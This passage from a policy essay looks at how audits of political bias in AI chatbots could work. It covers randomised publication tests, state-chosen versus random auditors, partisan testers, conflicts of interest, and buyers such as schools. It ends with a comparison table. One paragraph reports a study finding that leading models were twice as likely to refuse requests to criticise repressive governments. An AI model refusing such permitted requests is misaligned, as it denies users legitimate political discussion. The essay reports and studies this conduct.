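Google's record fits the idea that public pressure can make models more neutral. In 2023, Lott's site described Google's chatbot, then called Bard, as one of the most left-wing. Google then faced a scandal over Gemini's images, and by 2025 readers rated its models the most neutral. But the 2023 and 2025 tests differ, and Google might have made the same changes without any criticism.

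An outside tester could measure whether publishing a model's scores changes the model. The tester would score it on 100 topics, publish the results for a randomly chosen 50, and test all 100 again after the next major release. Suppose the gap between the two sides averaged 8 points in both halves at first, then fell to 5 points on the published topics and 7 on the others. Publication would account for about 2 of the 3 points of improvement on the published topics. The tester could detect whether the company had fixed only the published topics, which is the more worrying response. But if publication led the company to make its model more balanced on everything, both halves would improve equally and the tester would miss the effect.

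### Objections to auditors

Some critics fear that an auditor chosen by the state would enforce the government's opinions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that a future Federal Trade Commission could use the power it now claims over "accuracy" against a model's treatment of climate science, vaccine safety, or American history. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a permanent disclaimer.

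Choosing auditors at random would make it harder for officials to pick a friendly one, but an administration could still fill the list of eligible auditors with allies. Auditing a company against its own promises is safer. The three groups similarly suggest using benchmarks to back up claims that developers already make in their advertising. They don't think benchmarks are good enough to mandate yet, and they cite a review that found weaknesses in nearly every benchmark paper it examined.

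Leaving audits and evaluations to outsiders avoids an official viewpoint, but the outsiders may be partisan. After OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT was largely neutral in everyday use, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, disputed the finding. It cited ChatGPT answers that blamed Republicans for the government shutdown of 2025, when they held the majority, and for the one in 2013, when the group says they were in the minority. *Artificial Ignorance* (Welborn, 2026), published on a conservative website, promoted another critical study, from the group Just Facts.

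Partisans are often good at finding examples that a company's engineers wouldn't think to look for, but they are much less reliable at judging how common those examples are. A conservative group could publish ten of the 140 pairs in which the invented model favours the left, and a progressive group could publish ten of the 60 in which it favours the right. Every example would be real, but readers of the two lists would form opposite beliefs about the model.

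A joint test would be more convincing. Progressive and conservative groups could each write 500 of the question pairs, with results reported separately for each half. If the model favoured the left even on the pairs progressives wrote, few people could blame the choice of questions. The grading needs a similar safeguard, such as the standard of equal approval from both sides that Stray proposed in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). A partisan auditor would struggle to manipulate this standard without controlling who the raters are.

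Outside testers can have financial conflicts of interest too. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, yet it found OpenAI's model the most slanted. In *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, Constantin (2026) reports on research by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds. The Board found that leading models were twice as likely to refuse when asked to criticise repressive governments. Meta develops its own models, so a reader might reasonably want someone else to repeat the comparison. These connections don't show that either result is wrong, but testers should state them beside the score.

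### People who choose for others

Hardly any users will read an audit. It is more realistic to hope that journalists, employers, schools and public buyers will read it for them. In a school district with 20,000 pupils, only 20 to 40 would see the report if pupils opened it as rarely as software shoppers open licence agreements. But one purchasing officer who read it could choose a different chatbot for every pupil.

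Journalists reach the most people but leave out the most detail. In *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, Mediaite reported that all the chatbots in the Post's test leaned left. That is technically true of Gemini, whose few one-sided answers were all left-wing, but readers would not learn from that claim that Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time. The readers most likely to switch chatbots would have missed the most useful result, that a far more balanced one was available.

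Testers could reduce this problem by publishing their own one-sentence summary for each model, such as "Gave both sides in 93 of 100 answers". Reporters don't have to use it, but a sentence is easier to copy than a chart.

Schools have better reasons than most users to care about political balance, because their pupils can't choose another product for class. They also need results by topic, since a civics teacher who sets an essay on rent control has little use for an average that includes foreign policy. A school that tested a model on 20 matched pairs of prompts would learn almost nothing about which way it leans, but fifty schools that each tested 20 different pairs could pool all 1,000 and share the result.

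Most employers probably care more about price, security and accuracy than about politics. A newspaper, a polling company or a law firm with clients in both parties might be an exception. An employer can also correct a leaning without changing supplier by writing its own system prompt, but it would then need to test the chatbot again.

Public buyers have the most leverage, because they can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor supplies results or grants access. A state or city could make the contract conditional on a test by an auditor it picks at random, and publish the report. New York's experience suggests it should also check a sample of the reports thoroughly.

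All these readers have their own interests. An elected school board in a conservative district might use the scores to find a right-leaning chatbot, and a nervous employer might prefer one that refuses to discuss politics. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often any of them consult political scores. It would be fairly easy to find out by surveying purchasing officers or reading public contracts.

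The table compares the arrangements at each of the five steps from disclosure to behaviour. It separates company-hired auditors from randomly assigned ones because the Gujarat experiment found a large difference between them.

| Step | Company publishes its own test | Company hires an auditor | Regulator assigns an auditor at random | Outsiders test without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is accurate | Large tests on the real product, but the company picks the method and what to report | Doubtful. Auditors in Gujarat often reported what suited the client | Most likely to be honest, if the Gujarat result carries over. Still needs an agreed test | Varies widely. Often limited to the developer interface |
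| Users notice it | Rarely, unless it appears in the chatbot | Rarely. Few New York employers posted audits | Rarely, but a public register would help buyers | Sometimes, through news coverage |
| Users understand it | Seldom, if the result is a technical score | Seldom. New York's reports explained little | Depends on the format the regulator requires | Often, but headlines can distort it |
| Users believe it | Critics already dispute companies' results | Some will, though the company pays | More reason to, unless they distrust the government | Often depends on whether they trust the outlet or campaign group |
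| Someone acts on it | Mainly the company's own engineers | The company, which can also bury the report | Public buyers and schools, and the company if contracts depend on it | Journalists and critics first, and companies sometimes |
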